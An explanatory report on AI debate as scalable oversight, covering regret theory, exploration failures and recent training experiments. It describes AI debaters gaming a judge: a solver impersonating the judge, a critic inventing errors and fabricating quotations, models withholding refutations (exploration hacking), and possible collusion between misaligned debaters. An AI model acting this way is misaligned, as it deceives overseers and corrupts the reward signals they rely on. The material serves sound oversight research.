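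Adding random noise to each move's score before the oracle picks the highest fixes this. When heads and tails have nearly equal scores, the noise determines which one is picked, so Bob can't predict it. When one move is clearly better, the noise rarely changes the pick. With this kind of oracle, an older method called Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader keeps total regret over *T* rounds to the order of √(*T* ln *N*), where *N* is the number of moves.

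Average regret per round is on the order of √(ln *N* / *T*), so reaching an average of 0.01 takes about ln *N* / 0.0001 rounds, ignoring a constant factor. The number of rounds needed therefore grows with the logarithm of *N*, which is far smaller than *N* itself when *N* is large.

| Possible moves | ln *N* | Rounds needed for an average regret of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | about 7,000 |
| 361 | 5.9 | about 59,000 |
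| 10⁴⁷⁰ | 1,082 | about 11 million |

Going from two moves to 10⁴⁷⁰ multiplies the number of rounds by only about 1,600. Chen and colleagues also give a new method that also controls a second kind of regret, which is how much a player would have gained by replacing one particular move with another whenever they used it. Controlling this second kind matters mainly in games that aren't zero-sum. In a zero-sum debate, controlling the simpler kind is enough for average play to approach a Nash equilibrium.

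The theorem assumes an oracle that can find the best of 10⁴⁷⁰ possible replies, which is most of the difficulty. Debaters struggle to do this, and with an obfuscated argument it may be computationally infeasible. The oracle also has to add separate noise to the score of every sentence. The guarantee again covers only average play, so the last strategy could still be easy to exploit.

The researchers also ran a small experiment to test whether noise helps language models debate. GPT-3.5 played both debaters and the judge on 100 questions from the easier part of QuALITY, a reading comprehension test with long passages. Only the debaters could see the passage. One argued for the right answer and the other for the most tempting wrong one, for up to five rounds. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer.

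In the control version, the models always chose their most probable next word. The researchers tested three changes: adding noise to the probabilities that the debaters saw, letting the debaters choose their words more randomly, and doing both. All three led the judge to choose the right answer more often than in the control. Doing both helped most, and its improvement was statistically significant (*p* = 0.045 in a one-tailed test).

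With three versions to compare against the control, a result at that level could easily be luck. A standard correction would require *p* below about 0.017. The debaters also had no training between debates, and the researchers assigned their answers. So the experiment suggests that some randomness may improve a debate, but it doesn't test whether language models can learn an equilibrium or would choose honest answers at one.

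## What if training never discovers the refutation of a lie?

A debater can't learn to use a refutation that never comes up in training. The lie then keeps winning, although it would lose under optimal play. This is an exploration failure, and the debaters' win rates can look normal despite it.

### Learning only from what the debaters try

Suppose Alice tells a lie and Bob writes eight replies to it. In a common form of reinforcement learning, each reply gets a score equal to its reward minus the average reward of the group, and training makes replies with positive scores more likely. If one reply wins (reward 1) and seven lose (reward 0), the winning reply scores 1 − 1/8 = 0.875 and the losing replies score −0.125 each. If all eight lose, the average is 0, every score is 0, and Bob learns nothing from the lie.

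*POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) shows how often this happens on maths problems. A small language model had 32 attempts at each problem in a standard training collection and solved fewer than half of the problems even once. Training longer on the unsolved problems doesn't help while every attempt fails.

*CoScale-RL* (2026) gives a formula for how often a group of replies is useful, meaning that it contains both a win and a loss. If each reply wins with probability *p*, the probability that a group of *N* replies is useful is 1 − *p*^*N* − (1 − *p*)^*N*. For eight replies, this is 57% when *p* is 10%, and 8% when *p* is 1%. When *p* is one in a million, Bob learns from only about one group in 125,000.

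A debate judge can make this problem worse by rewarding Bob for something other than the refutation. In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, Bob's reward was his share of the judge's votes, and quibbling about ambiguous wording sometimes won him some of the votes but rarely a majority. A Bob who has never found the refutation can therefore spend a long time getting better at quibbling instead.

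### One debate in a million

Suppose Alice claims that a company made a profit and supports this with 1,400 pages of accounts. The claim is false because the company counted the same invoice twice, on two different pages. The judge would rule against Alice if Bob named those pages. But there are about a million pairs of pages, and Bob, who usually attacks the accounting assumptions, is no more likely to name the right pair than if he picked one at random.

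If training runs for 100,000 debates, the chance that the debater never picks the right pair is 0.999999^100,000, or about 90%. So there is only about a 10% chance that the refutation ever comes up in training.

| The refutation turns up once in | Chance of seeing it in 100,000 debates | Debates needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 debates | almost 100% | 3,000 |
| 100,000 debates | 63% | 300,000 |
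| 1 million debates | 10% | 3 million |
| 10 million debates | 1% | 30 million |

The 10% figure assumes that Alice tells the lie in every debate. If she tells it in one debate out of ten, Bob gets only 10,000 chances to refute it, and the figure falls to 1%.

Finding the refutation once may not be enough either. If one success made the refutation ten times as likely, it would still turn up only once in 100,000 debates. Qu and colleagues found that a model learned quickly after its first lucky success on a hard problem, but it was training on that problem alone. A debater training on many questions may not meet the same lie again for a long time.

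Until Bob learns the refutation, Alice wins more often by lying. Lying raises a debater's win rate whenever the opponent has less than an even chance of refuting the lie. Here that chance is about one in a million, so training pushes both debaters towards the lie. Once both tell it, each wins half the time, as two truthful debaters would.

Kenton and colleagues knew that debaters can keep learning while the win rate stays steady, so they also had each debater play against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent. Alice seemed to stop improving about 40% of the way through training and Bob about 25%, with no clear sign of cycles. This is a better test of whether learning has stopped than the win rate alone, but if no version of Bob has found the duplicated invoice, comparing the versions won't reveal it.

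Training is much more likely to discover a refutation if the judge rewards partial progress. Suppose a refutation has three independent parts, and Bob includes each part in one reply out of 100. All three appear together in one reply out of a million. But if each part earns him a few extra votes, he can learn them one at a time, and he should need only about 100 replies to find each one. Bob can't learn the refutation in the duplicated invoice example this way, because naming only one of the two pages proves nothing.

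### A reply that Bob never tries

Lechner and colleagues prove that a lie can persist indefinitely even when Bob has only two possible replies. In their example, the debaters face the same question repeatedly. Suppose the true answer is "yes". Alice chooses an answer and one of two arguments, without knowing which argument is sound. If she uses the sound argument, the judge rules for "yes" whatever Bob says. If she uses the other, which is empty, the judge agrees with Bob.

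| Alice's opening | Bob replies "yes" | Bob replies "no" |
|---|---|---|
| "yes", with the sound argument | Alice wins | Alice wins |
| "yes", with the empty argument | Alice wins | Bob wins |
| "no", with the sound argument | Bob wins | Bob wins |
| "no", with the empty argument | Bob wins | Alice wins |

Alice starts with one of the four openings at random, keeps it as long as it wins, and tries another when it loses. If Bob always contradicts her, only the first of the four wins, and she reaches it after 1.5 losses on average.

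If Bob always agrees with her, answering "no" with the empty argument never loses. Alice has a one in four chance of starting with it, and if she does, she gives the false answer forever. Over 1,000 debates, she gives on average at least 250 false answers but loses at most 1.5 debates, so a developer looking at her wins and losses would think she had almost mastered the game.

Bob's behaviour satisfies one standard definition of good play, even though it looks foolish. An Alice who always used the sound argument would beat him whatever he did, so all his strategies are equally good when judged by their worst-case losses. Lechner and colleagues propose judging him instead by his regret, which counts only the losses he could have avoided. By that measure, always agreeing with Alice is a bad strategy. This fixes the definition, but Bob still has to discover which losses he could have avoided.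 A little random experimentation is enough when he has two possible replies, but usually not when he has 10⁴⁷⁰.

They also describe a problem on which opposed debaters can be wrong half the time, even when each minimises regret, while debaters who cooperate to learn how the judge decides make at most one mistake. So they suggest exploring cooperative training. But cooperation would remove the opposed rewards that give debaters a reason to expose each other's lies.

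### Making the replies more varied

An obvious response is to make Bob's replies more random. Qu and colleagues tried this by rewarding a model for being less predictable on hard maths problems. The model solved about as few of them as before, and its word choice became so erratic that it never recovered.

They also tried mixing 256 hard problems with 256 easier ones, hoping that skills would carry over. The model improved quickly at first but ended up solving fewer hard problems than when it trained on the hard problems alone, because training concentrated on problems it could already solve. If debate training works the same way, practice on lies that Bob sometimes refutes could slow his progress on lies he never refutes.

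Qu and colleagues succeeded by giving the model a hint during training, in the form of the opening lines of a human-written solution. The model then solved about 10% more of the hard problems without hints. *When All Rollouts Fail* (2026) also uses experts' solutions to guide a model towards successes it wouldn't find alone. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) instead keeps sampling from the model until a correct solution appears, then has the model start from parts of that solution, so it doesn't need experts.

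These methods are harder to use in debate because somebody has to know part of the refutation or be able to recognise it. Irving and colleagues suggested training debaters partly on statements written by people, which could supply hints when people can find the flaw. When they can't, a developer could sample replies until one convinced the judge. In the duplicated invoice example, finding the refutation this way would take about a million replies on average, and a reply that fooled the judge might well turn up first.

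### When one network plays both sides

Self-play can make exploration failures more likely. Suppose a network has a 5% chance of being unable to detect a particular kind of flaw. If Alice gives a false answer because she can't detect the flaw, a Bob with the same network can't detect it either. A Bob trained separately, whose failures were independent of hers, would miss it only 5% of the time.

Real models are unlikely to be that independent, since they learn from much of the same text. In Go, even a program built on a different type of network had KataGo's weakness against ring attacks. Kenton and colleagues note that separate networks would also double the memory needed, although they might stop Alice's and Bob's training from interfering with each other.

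But self-play also gives Bob more chances to refute a lie that wins, because each side trains against the other's current best play and Alice tells winning lies more often. If she starts telling the lie in every debate instead of one in 100, Bob gets 100 times as many attempts. If he does find a refutation, Alice may also stop believing the lie, because they share a network. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that a critic who didn't train alongside Alice was no better than no critic.

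Wang and colleagues make the related point that self-play in Go tends to find the easy exploits and train them away. The remaining weaknesses are therefore ones that self-play is bad at finding, so more of the same training may not uncover them.

### Three explanations for a missing refutation

If Bob never refutes a lie, a developer needs to know why, because different causes call for different remedies.

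| Why the refutation is missing | Example | Would more attempts help? |
|---|---|---|
| Bob could find it, but training hasn't sampled it | the invoice that appears on two of 1,400 pages | yes, especially if Bob searches differently |
| Finding it takes too much computation | the false claim that RSA-2048 is prime, defended by splitting the range of possible factors | no, at any realistic number |
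| Bob could produce it, but holds it back | Bob notices the duplicated invoice and doesn't mention it | not while he keeps holding it back |

The invoice is easy to find once Bob thinks of sorting the invoices by number. The ring attack on KataGo was similar, since a human expert could learn it and use it reliably. The claim about RSA-2048 is an obfuscated argument, which Bob won't be able to refute no matter how long he trains.

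A model that holds back a refutation is doing what Buhl and colleagues call exploration hacking. It avoids a strategy that would earn a high reward so that training won't reinforce it. For example, a debater might avoid certain good counterarguments to keep people from learning about them. In 2026, Brown, Kirch and colleagues reported initial evidence that exploration hacking may be a more serious problem in debate than in ordinary reinforcement learning.

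All three can produce the same record of wins and losses, and so can a judge who rejects refutations. Kenton and colleagues saw this when they froze Alice's solutions and trained Bob with the right answers. Bob learned to label her solutions correct or incorrect accurately when they rewarded him for doing so, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the right verdict. His reward had stopped rising early in ordinary debate training, but evidently not because he was incapable of telling good solutions from bad ones.

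### What an exploration guarantee would provide

The safety argument by Buhl and colleagues needs training to reach an approximate global equilibrium, in which neither debater would gain much from any change to its play. A developer can observe that training has levelled off, but this shows only a local equilibrium, in which neither debater gains from small changes. Two debaters who both tell the lie about the company's profit could be in a local equilibrium even though a single unexplored reply would beat them both. The argument therefore also needs what Buhl and colleagues call an "exploration guarantee", which is evidence that a model isn't missing high rewards from strategies it hasn't explored.

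With a guarantee, a developer would only need to know that the model was earning nearly all the reward it could, not whether it was scheming. But the judge has to be reliable, or further exploration may only turn up better ways to fool it. A guarantee also wouldn't help with RSA-2048, because Bob forgoes no reward if no feasible reply would earn him more.

Buhl and colleagues say that nobody currently knows how to get an exploration guarantee. They call this a major gap in their argument and offer some early ideas for filling it.

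### Sharing activations

Irving and colleagues (2018) suggested letting debaters see each other's activations, which might make some refutations easier to find. If Alice's activations encode the fact that an invoice appears twice, Bob might be able to read this directly instead of searching a million pairs of pages. Training has to treat the shared activations as fixed inputs, because otherwise it could adjust Alice's activations to mislead Bob.

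Sharing activations would help much less with a flaw that neither debater has noticed, and it can't supply an answer that neither can compute. If Bob is holding back refutations, he could ignore what he reads in the activations.

The 2018 paper didn't test the idea. Kenton and colleagues gave their debaters much less access than this. Bob saw Alice's finished solution but not the written reasoning behind it.

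### Training against a frozen opponent

A developer can also stop training Alice and continue training Bob against her. If her reward falls sharply, Bob has found something that the earlier training missed. If it hardly falls, Buhl and colleagues would count that as evidence that Alice wasn't holding back.

A failed search for a refutation is stronger evidence that none exists if the search was likely to find one. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the debaters have missed a refutation. If extra training would find an existing refutation only 10% of the time, a failure lowers that chance to 47%. If it would find one 95% of the time, a failure lowers the chance to 5%. The developer usually doesn't know whether the training's success rate is closer to 10% or 95%.

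Researchers have tried this method most thoroughly in Go, where it exposed KataGo's ring weakness. Wang and colleagues started their adversary from a random network, partly to encourage it to find weaknesses instead of just getting better at Go. A random network loses almost every game to KataGo, so they first trained the adversary against earlier, weaker versions and moved to stronger ones as its win rate rose. A developer could similarly train a new Bob against earlier versions of Alice. But a Bob that started from a random network would first have to learn language, and he may pick up some of Alice's blind spots while learning it.

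The search may also need repeating. After KataGo's developer added positions from one of the new ring attacks to KataGo's training, Tseng and colleagues trained another successful adversary from the same one they had started with before.

In the closest test in debate, Kenton and colleagues trained Bob against frozen solutions, but they used the right answers. Without those answers, a developer can't easily tell a real refutation from a trick that fools the judge. And if Bob is the one holding back, Alice's reward may not fall at all.

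### Sampling many replies

Another idea is best-of-*n* sampling, in which a model that the developer trusts, probably a weaker one, writes *n* replies to the same argument and the developer keeps the one that the judge likes best. If Bob beats a certain lie 20% of the time, and the best of 100 replies from the trusted model beats it 60% of the time, Bob's win rate against that lie is apparently at least 40 percentage points lower than it could be. The gap could be larger, because a stronger model or more samples might do better still.

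The method is good at detecting refutations that are fairly common in the trusted model's replies. But if one in a million replies mentions the duplicated invoice, a sample of 100 has a one in 10,000 chance of including such a reply.

Picking the best of many replies also selects for the judge's mistakes, even if every reply is worthless. Having the judge evaluate the chosen reply again would expose most lucky wins, but not a reply that wins because of a consistent weakness in the judge.

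Arcadia Alignment, a research group, has used best-of-*n* sampling on debaters, though as a cheap substitute for training and not to measure unclaimed reward.

### Predicting the returns to exploration

Buhl and colleagues also suggest training a separate model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring. If its predictions were reliable, a developer could continue training until the expected gain was small, without having to find every refutation.

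They don't report having tried this, and it isn't clear where the training examples would come from. Suppose a developer searches for refutations of 1,000 lies and finds 300. The other 700 examples would train the predictor to predict no gain from exploration, even though a longer search might have refuted some of those lies. The predictor would then be most misleading about lies whose refutations are hard to find, like the one in the company's accounts.

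Buhl and colleagues' other suggestions involve studying the network itself, for instance to predict whether training levelled off because the debaters reached an equilibrium or because they failed to explore. The researchers strongly expect an exploration guarantee to require new techniques of this kind.

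## What happened when language models were trained to debate?

Training against a critic has made a language model's answers more accurate without making the critic honest. The clearest evidence comes from experiments that Kenton and colleagues published in August 2026. Their model got better at solving maths problems, but as the critic it also learned to quibble, exaggerate and, when the judge was weak, invent errors.

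### The experiments of 2024

Three earlier studies looked at whether debates between language models help a judge who knows less than the debaters. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories from the QuALITY reading test. Only the debaters could read the story. One defended the right answer and the other defended a tempting wrong one. A program marked which of their quotations came from the story.

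The researchers compared debate with two alternatives, giving the judge no help and giving the judge a consultant, a single model that argued for the wrong answer half the time.

| Judge | Accuracy with no help | With a consultant | With a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| people | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues made their debaters more persuasive without training them, by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model expected to work best. Verdicts became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were. Khan and colleagues call this "weak evidence" that optimal play produces true information. Their debaters were far from optimal, though. When people judged a debate wrongly, it was usually because the debater with the right answer had picked poor quotations.

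*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine sets of questions, including some on maths, logic and images. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. But when the judge could see the same material as the debaters, debate was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone.

The researchers also examined debates in which one side argued for the answer the model would have given by itself. When that answer was wrong, the judge noticed much more often if an opponent argued against it than if a consultant argued for it unopposed. However, they had reused debates with assigned sides and picked out the debater whose side matched the model's own answer, so the model hadn't chosen the answer in order to win.

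Unlike those two studies, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) trained its debaters, again using QuALITY stories that the judge couldn't see. The researchers had a small Llama 3 model write two versions of a speech, estimated which would leave the judge more confident in the model's side, and trained the model towards that version. Its win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. The trained model's speeches contained almost twice as many quoted words.

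The debaters' replies to each other seemed to matter little. Judges were right 77% of the time after a debate, and 75% of the time after reading speeches for both answers written by models that hadn't seen the other side's case. In this experiment, most of the benefit came from seeing the evidence for both answers together, whereas Irving and colleagues had expected debate to work because debaters can refute lies.

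None of the three studies could show whether a debater would choose to tell the truth. If a researcher decides which answer a debater defends, training can make it better at defending that answer but can't teach it to choose a true one. The hidden stories also made lies unusually easy to check. As Khan and colleagues point out, without verified quotations a debater could have made up a different story. Earlier training had also encouraged their models to be honest, which may have put the side defending the false answer at a disadvantage.

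### A solver who picks her own answer

Kenton's team removed both of these limits in 2026. In their setup, Alice, Bob and the judge all see the same maths problem. Alice works out her own answer, Bob writes a critique of her solution, and the judge decides whether her final answer is right.

One Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model played both Alice and Bob. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout training. The judge could solve about 67% of the test problems by itself. The debating model started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

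The problems resemble those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult school competition. In the debate training, the researchers used the true answers only to measure the results, and each debater's reward was its share of the judge's votes. For comparison, they also trained Alice alone on the judge's votes, and trained her on the true answers.

| How Alice trained | Peak accuracy on new problems |
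|---|---|
| alone, on the judge's votes | 72.6% |
| against Bob, on the judge's votes | 74.7% |
| alone, on the true answers | 77.3% |

Adding Bob closed about 45% of the gap between the two ways of training her alone. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate's peak is really higher, which they admit is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The comparison also includes only three training runs without Bob and four with him.

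Accuracy after the peak matters more than the two-point difference. When Alice trained alone, her accuracy fell while her reward kept rising, but when she trained with Bob, her accuracy stayed close to its peak. A developer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, and so can't know when to stop training. The researchers used the true answers to find the peak, so the table makes training without Bob look better than it would be in practice.

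Training with debate was slower, however. To keep it stable with two players, the researchers made each learning step a quarter of the usual size, and only about half of each batch trained the model to solve problems.

### What happened to the judge

Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge's accuracy with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if every verdict is right and 0 if the verdicts have no relation to the truth. It falls if the judge accepts more wrong answers or rejects more right ones.

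| Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Alice's wins | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 30 | 120 | 0.61 |
| 95 | 80 | 175 | 0.23 |

Alice wins far more often in the second case because the judge has become much worse at spotting wrong solutions. The real judge also got worse when Alice trained alone, with the coefficient falling steadily as her reward rose. When she trained with Bob, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer.

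When trained without Bob, Alice learned to insert comments that pretended to come from the judge or from Bob. About 90% of her solutions included them by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. She also adopted an authoritative tone and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. When trained against Bob, Alice didn't learn to impersonate anyone, though she still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed.

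Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found an even wider gap between approval and accuracy. Zhou had a small model answer school maths problems with little reasoning and judge its own answers, then trained it on those verdicts. The share of answers it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. The training had no critic, so no model was rewarded for exposing a wrong answer.

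Other models made similar mistakes. Three judges from different model families unanimously accepted 55% of the wrong answers. When Zhou made a judge write down its own answer first, it accepted only 1% of wrong answers, compared with 72% when it was just told to recompute the answer. This is simpler than debate, but it requires a judge that can usually solve the problem.

Kenton's team tried two other ways to help the judge. In one, the judge compared two of Alice's solutions, and Alice learned to exploit the judge faster than before. In the other, Alice had to write in short numbered steps, which lowered her peak accuracy and led to worse exploitation later.

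The researchers don't fully understand why Bob worked better. One clue is that in runs with only a fifth of the training problems, learning to persuade the judge carried over to new problems better than learning mathematics did. They suggest that the judge may have much the same weakness on every problem, while each problem needs its own mathematics. If so, a trick Alice discovers on a few problems can soon earn her votes on all of them, unless someone points it out.

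### Did the debaters settle down?

If training stops at a good moment in a cycle, a model could look accurate but get worse with more training. Kenton and colleagues saw no clear sign of cycling in matches against slightly earlier and later opponents, which is some reassurance. Alice's accuracy also levelled off at about the time she stopped gaining on Bob.

The opponents came from within 5% of the training run on either side, so the matches could reveal a debater whose method beats the current opponent but loses to a recent one. They could miss a slower cycle, in which Alice forgets how to counter a trick that Bob last used much earlier. The researchers also didn't freeze the finished Alice and train a new critic to beat her, the method other researchers used to find KataGo's weaknesses.

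### Telling the debaters to mislead

In the prompted-misalignment test, Alice eventually ignored the instruction to give wrong answers. At first she followed it, sometimes clumsily. She jumped without explanation to answers that her own working didn't support, and once wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer".

With or without Bob, wrong answers usually lost votes, so Alice's peak accuracy was similar whether or not she had received the instruction. But with Bob, the judge stayed more reliable and Alice's accuracy held up better after the peak.

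The researchers repeated the test with a judge who couldn't reason before answering and had to reply in fewer than 50 words. When Alice trained alone with this judge, she learned to ignore her instruction to mislead the judge over about the first fifth of training, then learned to exploit the judge. With Bob, her accuracy recovered to about its usual peak, even when he was also told to mislead the judge and kept inventing errors.

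Alice learned from the rewards to disobey an instruction to mislead, because giving a wrong answer was a poor way to win votes. Bob didn't learn this from the same rewards, because inventing an error was a good way for him to win votes. Kenton and colleagues describe this as a relatively mild test. They haven't yet tried it on a model that learned to mislead people in earlier training and so would have no instruction to ignore.

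### What Bob learned

Bob had an advantage over Alice because he could read her solution before choosing his attack, while she had to write one that would survive any attack. In the preliminary runs without word limits, Alice's accuracy collapsed when Bob won almost every debate. The researchers then limited his critiques to between 50 and 150 words, depending on the run, and reduced his reward if he went over. He could still reason privately at any length.

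The limit stopped Bob from overwhelming the judge but didn't make him argue fairly. He pointed out some real gaps in Alice's reasoning, but he also quibbled, used bold type and capital letters, and demanded that the judge reject solutions for a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". The "Honest Broker" instructions, which described misleading the judge as a failure of his role, made no difference in the end.

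He was worse with the weakened judge, making up quotations from Alice's solution and falsely accusing her of misreading the problem. Most of his valid criticisms were about her copying mistakes.

This judge was most reliable, and Alice most accurate, when Alice could reply to Bob's critique. Both measures were lower with only the critique, and lowest when Alice trained alone. With a reply, Alice was almost as accurate as she was with the standard judge and no reply. Her replies were full of capital letters and accusations against Bob, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics, even though neither debater set a good example of this. With the standard judge, a reply brought no benefit in preliminary runs.

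The rewards explain much of Bob's behaviour. At Alice's peak, about three quarters of her answers were right, and when she was right, every vote Bob won was a mistake by the judge. If she were right 95% of the time, Bob could earn a reward in 19 out of 20 debates only by misleading the judge. As Alice improves, Bob therefore spends more of his training attacking correct answers.

In the game that Irving and colleagues proposed, both debaters can give the true answer. Bob has no such option here.

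Kenton and colleagues accept this. They plan to give users only Alice's first answer, so they care about Bob only as a way to improve it. They compare him to a highly motivated lawyer who argues a case regardless of the truth, and say the method can be working correctly even if he lies. They are concerned instead that his attacks were often silly, and that the word limit may keep him from explaining a subtle flaw.

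### How a misled judge can still teach

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a similar experiment by another team, in which the solver's answers became more accurate even though the critic was exploiting the judge with spurious objections. Both can happen at once because Alice only needs a judge who accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, even if that judge isn't usually right. In this invented example, 75% of her answers are right.

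| Bob's critiques | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| mostly fair | 80% | 40% | 75% |
| harsh about everything | 25% | 5% | 42.5% |
| so persuasive that the judge rejects everything | 0% | 0% | 25% |

In the second row, most of the judge's verdicts are wrong, but the judge is still 20 percentage points more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one, so Alice should keep trying to be right. In the third row, her reward doesn't depend on whether she is right, so it can't teach her to be. This may be why her accuracy collapsed when Bob had no word limit.

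Both experiments therefore found better answers alongside misleading critiques. They differ mainly in how reliable the judge remained. The other team used easier problems, which its model and judge could already handle almost perfectly. Kenton's team thinks the others limited their model's private reasoning to 768 tokens (fragments of words) to leave room for improvement. Kenton's team used harder problems and more capable models, and adjusted all of the model's weights in training. With so many differences, we can't tell which of them kept the judge reliable.

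### Does the critic need training?

Arcadia Alignment tested how much a stronger critic adds, using best-of-*n* sampling instead of training. For each question, its researchers generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. They could then use the judge's scores to simulate a solver that picks the best of *n* solutions against a critic that picks the best of *m* critiques. The main test used 10 programming questions from a set of 28 questions in three subjects.

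On the programming questions, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone led to more wins but lower accuracy. Adding an ordinary critic reversed the fall in accuracy. Choosing the strongest of ten critiques brought no significant further gain on average.

Results varied across the ten questions. On five, stronger critics helped because they could work out an input on which the program failed. On another, even the strongest critic couldn't find such an input, and choosing the most persuasive critique lowered accuracy.

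One of the published critiques shows that a judge can reach the right verdict from a faulty argument. The program was supposed to calculate how many random moves it takes, on average, to visit every point of a network. The critic tested it on a centre point with two neighbours, starting from the centre. The program returned 6, but the correct answer is 5. The critic wrongly gave the answer as 4, and the judge's estimate of the chance that the program was correct still fell to zero.

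The right answer is 5. The first move always reaches one neighbour. After that, each attempt to reach the other takes two moves and succeeds half the time, which adds four moves on average. The program was wrong, so the judge was right to reject it, but the critic's calculation was wrong too.

The finding that an ordinary critic is enough seems to conflict with preliminary runs by Kenton's team, in which training with a fixed critic did no better than training without one. The difference could come from how strongly the solver is optimized against the judge. A long training run can teach a model a trick that works on every question, but picking the best of ten or twenty solutions to one question can't. A fixed critic might expose Alice's first tricks but miss later ones. Arcadia Alignment also suspects that training the critic may help only once the solver has begun to exploit the ordinary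 one.

### When the judge can use a critic

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, compared debate with a setup in which a solver defends its own answer unopposed. In the debates, a critic could agree or disagree with the solver. They didn't train the models, and they gave right and wrong answers equal weight when scoring the judge.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in the judge's score with a critic |
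|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | grid puzzles | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | grid puzzles | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | programming | +7.3 or +14.0 points, depending on the judge's instructions |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | programming | +1.4 points, not significant |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | programming | −0.2 points, not significant |

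In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critique instead of checking it. For example, among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, the gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of those it reached without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% of those it reached with one. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge.

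Unlike Bob, who erred by attacking right answers, these untrained critics mostly erred by approving wrong ones. The difference makes sense because nobody had rewarded them for winning. Testing a critic before training may therefore be a poor way to predict how it will behave afterwards. A judge who can safely trust an honest critic's summary may need to check every claim once the critic has learned what wins votes.

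Training can also change whether the first condition holds. Bob shares a network with Alice, so as she learns to solve problems the judge can't, he should get better at recognising mistakes the judge would miss. Whether he uses that ability depends on the rewards, and he may find it easier to bluff.

### Better answers from unreliable arguments

The experiments support the idea that a true answer can be the best opening, at least on average and for problems of this kind. Nobody told Alice the right answers, but she learned to give more of them because they won more votes. About 25% of her answers were still wrong at the peak, but 23% were wrong even when she trained on the true answers, so most of her errors probably came from the difficulty of the problems.

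That is weaker than the premise that the judge will reject every false answer after the best reply. The judge still accepted some wrong answers, and the experiments don't show whether a better critique would have led it to reject them. Accuracy also can't show whether Alice made a mistake or knew the right answer and gave another because it would win.

The judge's task in these experiments also differed from the one in the theory. Irving and colleagues wanted a single flaw to defeat an argument, but here the judge had to rule on the final answer, which can be right even if the reasoning is faulty. If Bob truthfully points out a gap in Alice's proof, the judge may have to solve the problem independently to know whether her answer is correct. An honest critique can therefore lead to a wrong verdict, just as the critic's bad arithmetic led to a right one.

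Opposed rewards kept the debaters in conflict, since Bob conceded less as training went on. But this doesn't show that opposed rewards would stop debaters that were already colluding. Kenton and colleagues started with a model they had no reason to think would collude, and they warn that models that are already misaligned could easily work together to fool the judge.

The results went against the hope that both debaters would become honest. Bob used more tricks as training went on, so a lack of training can't explain them. The tricks may still not be optimal play, because a better critic might win more votes by finding real errors. But when Alice was right, her answer had no errors to find, and training still rewarded whatever objection the judge would accept.

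To test whether Alice's improvement lasts outside training, the researchers measured her first answers to problems she hadn't trained on, because they expect people to use the model's first answers. The results are good evidence that the improvement carries over to new competition problems of the same type. For tasks without clear answers, such as open-ended research, the researchers suggest measuring progress with the verdicts of a more powerful model that plays no part in training. A higher score would then show that Alice agreed with that model more often, which could happen if she learned its mistakes or if she was right more often.

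## Does winning with true answers make a debater honest?

Suppose a homeowner asks whether a damp wall needs rebuilding. It doesn't, because the damp comes from a blocked gutter. Alice can win the debate by answering "no", but that alone doesn't make her honest.

| What Alice does | Correct answer? | Says only true things? | Believes what she says? |
|---|---|---|---|
| says "no" and cites a survey she made up | yes | no | no |
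| says "no", though she thinks the wall does need rebuilding | yes | yes | no |
| says "no" and blames groundwater, because the judge is sure that all damp rises from the ground | yes | no | no |
| says "no" and mentions only facts that make the neighbour's pipes look responsible | yes | yes | yes |
| says nobody can tell without opening up the wall, though she knows the answer | gives none | no | no |

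### Statements, beliefs and facts

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) calls an AI system truthful if it says only true things, honest if it says only things it believes, and undeluded if it believes only true things. A system that is honest and undeluded must be truthful, but an honest system with false beliefs will say false things when it states those beliefs.

By these definitions, Alice is honest in the fourth row of the table. Evans and colleagues cover her behaviour there under "broad truthfulness", which also requires a system not to mislead people with true statements. They think we should want broad truthfulness from AI, but that it is too vague to enforce. In the fuller sense of honesty, which rules out trying to mislead, Alice is dishonest in all five rows.

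Evans and colleagues also think that a fully truthful system would almost certainly be honest. This seems right, since it would be hard to say only true things while disbelieving many of them. But the argument from optimal play covers only Alice's opening answer, not the many statements she makes after it.

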